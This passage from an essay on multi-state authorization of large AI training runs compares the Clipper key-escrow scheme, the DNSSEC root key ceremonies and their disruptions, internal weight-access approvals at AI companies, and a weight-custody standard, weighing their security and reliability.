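The official account of the system comes from Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, published in September 1994. Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it for the government. A wiretap would have worked as follows:

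1. Officers from both agencies attended when a secure facility programmed the chips. A computer gave each chip its own unit key, split the key into two parts and wrote the encrypted parts to floppy disks, one set for each agency.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for the conversation. Each chip then sent a 128-bit access field. This held the temporary key, encrypted with the unit key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. A second layer of encryption, with a key common to all the chips, covered the whole field.
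3. Police recorded the call, removed the outer layer and read the serial number.
4. They sent the number to both agencies with proof of their legal authority, and officers from each agency brought its part of the unit key.
5. A special processor combined the parts, recovered the temporary key and decrypted the call.

The split was simpler than Shamir's. For a unit key of 1011, the computer might pick the random string 0110. It compares the two digit by digit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, which gives 1101. One agency keeps 0110 and the other 1101. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but comparing them in the same way recovers 1011.

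This was a 2-of-2 rule, but the two holders, NIST and a division of the Treasury, were not very independent because both answered to the president. Reassembling the split key created another weakness, as it does in any such system. Once the agencies released their parts, the police processor held the complete unit key, which could decrypt every call from that telephone. Police had to erase the key by the end of the authorized period and send both agencies a confirmation.

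Blaze found a different weakness in 1994, while experimenting with a related card that the NSA had supplied. Users had to send the access field because a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received one that looked valid. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the field contained the real temporary key. It could check only the checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore find an acceptable fake field by trying about that many random ones. The conversation would still be protected by the government's strong encryption, but the police could not use the field to decrypt it.

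Denning and Smid answered that the search would take about 42 minutes, too long for a telephone call, and that AT&T's device gave users no way to test fields. They conceded that the search might work for e-mail, but said later cards could lock after too many failures. NIST maintained in June 1994 that the technology had met its basic design objective. These answers were fair for telephones, but nobody had needed to break the encryption, because the part that enforced the policy was much weaker.

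Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, and the devices cost more than $1,000 each, while software could encrypt messages for almost nothing. Critics asked why criminals would choose encryption the government had announced it could read, and why anyone should trust a secret NSA algorithm. They also worried about theft from a growing store of keys. Officials proposed similar plans under the name "key recovery", then relaxed the export rules and gave up.

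The loss of access did less harm than officials had predicted, at least at first. Blaze cites a government report on 3,194 wiretaps in one year. Investigators encountered encryption in six, and it did not prevent them from getting evidence in any of those cases. They could often get the unencrypted text from a computer at either end of the conversation. Encrypted messaging has become far more common since Blaze wrote, so the figures are a poor guide to police work today. But they are a reason to ask whether inspections and chip accounting could achieve most of what states want from a shared veto.

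### Expert warnings and the Apple case

Blaze and ten other specialists assessed the successors to Clipper in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They concluded that building in fast, secret access for police would make encryption less secure, more expensive and harder to use. They also noted that nobody had run such a system for thousands of agencies and millions of users.

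The same eleven researchers and four colleagues returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after American and British officials had renewed their demands for access. Modern messaging software deletes keys soon after use, so a later theft exposes little. If companies had to provide access, they would have to keep those keys, and the stored keys would attract attackers. The requirement would also make systems more complex, and so more prone to flaws. If one country could demand access to a messaging service, others would demand it too.

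Officials replied that industry had not looked hard enough for a solution. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told senators in July 2015 that he was not sure companies had really tried. In October the Obama administration decided not to seek legislation.

Britain went further with a 2016 law that lets the government give a company a "technical capability notice", which obliges it to keep the ability to help with investigations. One such notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, where Apple cannot reach them. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025 after receiving the notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

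For almost two years the government would not admit that the notice existed. It told the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that confirming it would damage national security. Apple and several campaigners replied that the public already knew (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled against the government on this point. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and that the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple users outside Britain could still turn the feature on.

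A government could give a chipmaker a similar secret order to weaken the licence check, so the five states have another reason to inspect chips and firmware themselves.

### Which objections apply to training runs

The warning about complexity also applies to a guarantee processor. Clipper's designers got its enforcement wrong even though it depended on a single 16-bit check. A guarantee processor would have to check signatures, count operations, track data between chips and keep time while its owner tried to deceive it.

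Avoidance and cost are smaller problems for AI chips than they were for telephones, at least for the largest training runs. Anyone could use free software instead of Clipper, but software can't replace 100,000 AI chips. Petrie's security blocks would also take up little of each chip, so they should add little to its cost.

Scale is also less of a problem if states approve whole training runs. Five governments reviewing a few dozen requests a year would have a much easier task than a key escrow system handling requests from thousands of police forces at any hour. The problem would return if states licensed individual chips.

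The objection about old messages does not apply to signing keys, which cannot decrypt anything, but it does apply to any copies that governments keep of a company's code and training plans. If each of the five governments kept a copy, a thief would need to steal only one. If each copy had an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, there would be a 23 per cent chance of at least one theft, however many signatures a run required. This is another reason to prefer hashes and confidential tests to full copies.

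Sharing the keys also partly settles which governments get access. No member could act alone, but states without a key would still depend on others' decisions.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Because attackers can forge its answers, engineers added a system of signatures called DNSSEC. Each level of the naming hierarchy certifies the keys of the level below, and a single key, the root key signing key, is at the top. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, store the public half of this root key, much as AI chips would store the states' public keys.

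Managing the key is one of the IANA functions, which an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN carries out. Copies are kept in HSMs at two secure sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The HSMs never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to a participant's account in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).

Outsiders called trusted community representatives take part in every use of the key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 crypto officers, seven for each site, and seven holders of recovery shares, with 12 people in reserve. The officers come from countries including Chile, Sri Lanka, Sweden, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, and the recovery group includes one person from China and two from the United States. Representatives may not be directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains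 the root zone.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two thresholds. Three of a site's seven officers must insert their cards to activate an HSM. If the HSMs fail, five of the seven recovery holders can rebuild the key that encrypts the backups.

| Task | Rule | Chance that thieves hold enough | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate the HSM | 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
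| Decrypt a backup | 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

The percentages are based on the same illustrative 5 and 10 per cent as before. The lower threshold suits a routine task that safes, guards and witnesses also protect. The higher threshold suits shares kept by holders around the world. Even five of those shares are useless without an encrypted backup from one of the sites.

The HSM contains the whole private key, and the officers' cards only switch the HSM on, so neither rule is a threshold signature. The policy prints the PIN that all the cards share, 11223344. Security comes from locks, sealed bags and people watching one another.

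A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). At the ceremony, staff follow a script that sets out each step, while outside witnesses watch and anyone with a concern can interrupt. ICANN streams the event and publishes the videos, scripts and software, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), a presentation by the head of IANA.

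The ceremony approves the signing keys that Verisign uses for the daily work, so the best-protected key is used only about four times a year. This is the kind of delegation considered earlier for chip licences. The policy also limits the damage from a bad signature. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days in the future, and the key may sign only the root's set of keys or a proof that its holder possesses the key.

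Auditors examine the arrangement every year, and the latest audit was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions (IANA, 2026). Recovery holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. The five states could copy that rule with little effort.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

Root key signing ceremonies ran for ten years before staff met a problem they could not solve on the day of the ceremony. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) explains that on 11 February 2020, workers went to upgrade the lock on a safe in El Segundo and found that the combination no longer released the bolt. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the drilling triggered the lock's defences against burglars. Staff worried that the representatives would have to fly home before the safe was open. They held the ceremony four days late.

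Nobody on the internet noticed, because the new signatures were for April to June. Early renewals would give the five states the same protection.

The coronavirus pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, due in April. Without that ceremony, the supply of signatures would have run out at the end of June. *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reported the ICANN board's warning. Staff considered removing the signatures from the root zone altogether as a last resort. Davies observed that spreading roles around the world, which protects against collusion, is "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat."

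The calculation above gives a 0.02 per cent chance that too few officers are available, but it assumes that their absences are independent. That assumption failed when closed borders kept almost everyone away at once.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, ICANN had four of the seven officers send their credentials to four of its employees in Los Angeles. Seven people carried out the ceremony on site while the officers took part by video, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The team produced nine months of signatures instead of three, and ICANN released them three months at a time because signatures made long in advance are a risk if stolen.

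When staff first suggested using the credentials without their owners, Myasoedov (2020) warned on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the model. The ceremony went well, and confidence survived, probably because ICANN had discussed the plan in public and the officers had agreed to it. But for one day ICANN's own employees held enough cards to operate the key. Rival governments could hardly hand their keys to one another's officials in an emergency, so they would need backup signers at home and secure sites in several countries.

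ICANN could also have opened the officers' deposit boxes by force. It had already drilled out the boxes of two representatives who had resigned. So the 3-of-7 rule guards against secret misuse by a few insiders, and Davies describes undetected access as the main threat the design addresses. The rule would not stop an operator who openly seized the key, or the US government, since both sites are in the United States. The representatives also have little reason to refuse. They check that the procedure is correct and have no stake in blocking the result, unlike a state asked to approve a rival's training run.

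### Changing the root key

Replacing the root key means changing the public key in resolvers worldwide. ICANN first publishes the new key, signed with the old one. Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust the new key after observing it for 30 days, and ICANN later switches to it.

The first change happened on 11 October 2018, a year later than planned, according to Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. ICANN had postponed it because data suggested that too many resolvers still lacked the new key. Four days after the change, ICANN (2018) found no sign that it had persistently affected a significant number of users.

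ICANN meant to change the key every three years, but the next change came after eight. The pandemic interrupted the preparations. ICANN then generated a key in 2023 but had to abandon it because the HSM model had reached the end of its life, according to slides published by NOG.fi. It generated another in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

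Before the switch, ICANN counted more than 95 per cent of reporting resolvers as ready. On 15 October it announced that the switch had gone to plan and that it was investigating reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The old key remains trusted until ICANN revokes it, which it plans to do on 11 January 2027.

These changes are good evidence that the world can replace a widely trusted key without much disruption. They are weaker evidence about an emergency, because nobody had stolen the old key. A thief could have used it to vouch for a false successor. The new key was also public for 21 months before it took over, while the 100,000-chip cluster could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in less than four months.

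The incentives to update also differ. A resolver that misses the change can no longer verify answers, so its operator has a strong reason to update, but a chip owner who profits from a stolen key has no such reason unless the firmware expires. If 5 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips missed a change, about a million chips would still accept the stolen key, ten times as many as in the example cluster.

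### Approvals inside AI companies

AI developers already require more than one person's approval for some decisions. OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that access to storage containing model weights requires approval from several people. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to weights among its security measures.

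Such rules protect a company from a disloyal employee or a hacker who has taken over one account, but they do not protect outsiders from the company, because all the approvers work for it and its management can change the rules. They also apply to weights that already exist, whereas the five states would decide whether a company could create new weights.

The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, lets developers keep control over weights on other people's computers. It keeps a model encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the customer's machine requests a nonce from a key broker and returns an attestation that ties the nonce to the software it is running. The broker checks the attestation and,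 if everything matches, releases the decryption key to that software alone.

This closely resembles the licence protocol for chips, with two large differences. One developer, rather than a group of states, sets the conditions, and the chip can still do other work after a refusal.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's side in a single ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. The standard is also still vulnerable to physical attacks like those of 2025, because a broker cannot tell when an attestation comes from a stolen key.

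### The systems compared

The root key has by far the best record of the systems in the table, but it has never had to hold up against the people who own the equipment, which the training proposal would have to do from the first day.

| System | Who holds the keys or shares | What they permit | Main adversary | Frequency of use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Two US agencies, both needed | Decrypting calls from one telephone | Users who evade the access field; thieves of stored keys | At each authorized wiretap | One full product; abandoned in the 1990s |
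| DNSSEC root key | Seven officers per site, three needed; seven recovery holders, five needed | Signing the keys for the next quarter | Thieves and colluding insiders | About four times a year | In use since 2010; two key changes; 16 clean audits |
| Approval inside an AI company | Employees of that company | Access to model weights | Hackers and disloyal employees | When staff need access | Described in the companies' own statements |
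| Weight Custody Manifest | A key broker that applies the developer's conditions | Decrypting weights on approved hardware | Customers or intruders who want to copy the weights | At each launch of the model | Developer preview; public demonstration with synthetic evidence |
| Multi-state authorization | Several states, for example three of five needed | Starting a large training run | The chips' owner, perhaps with a government's help | Perhaps a few dozen times a year | No prototype |
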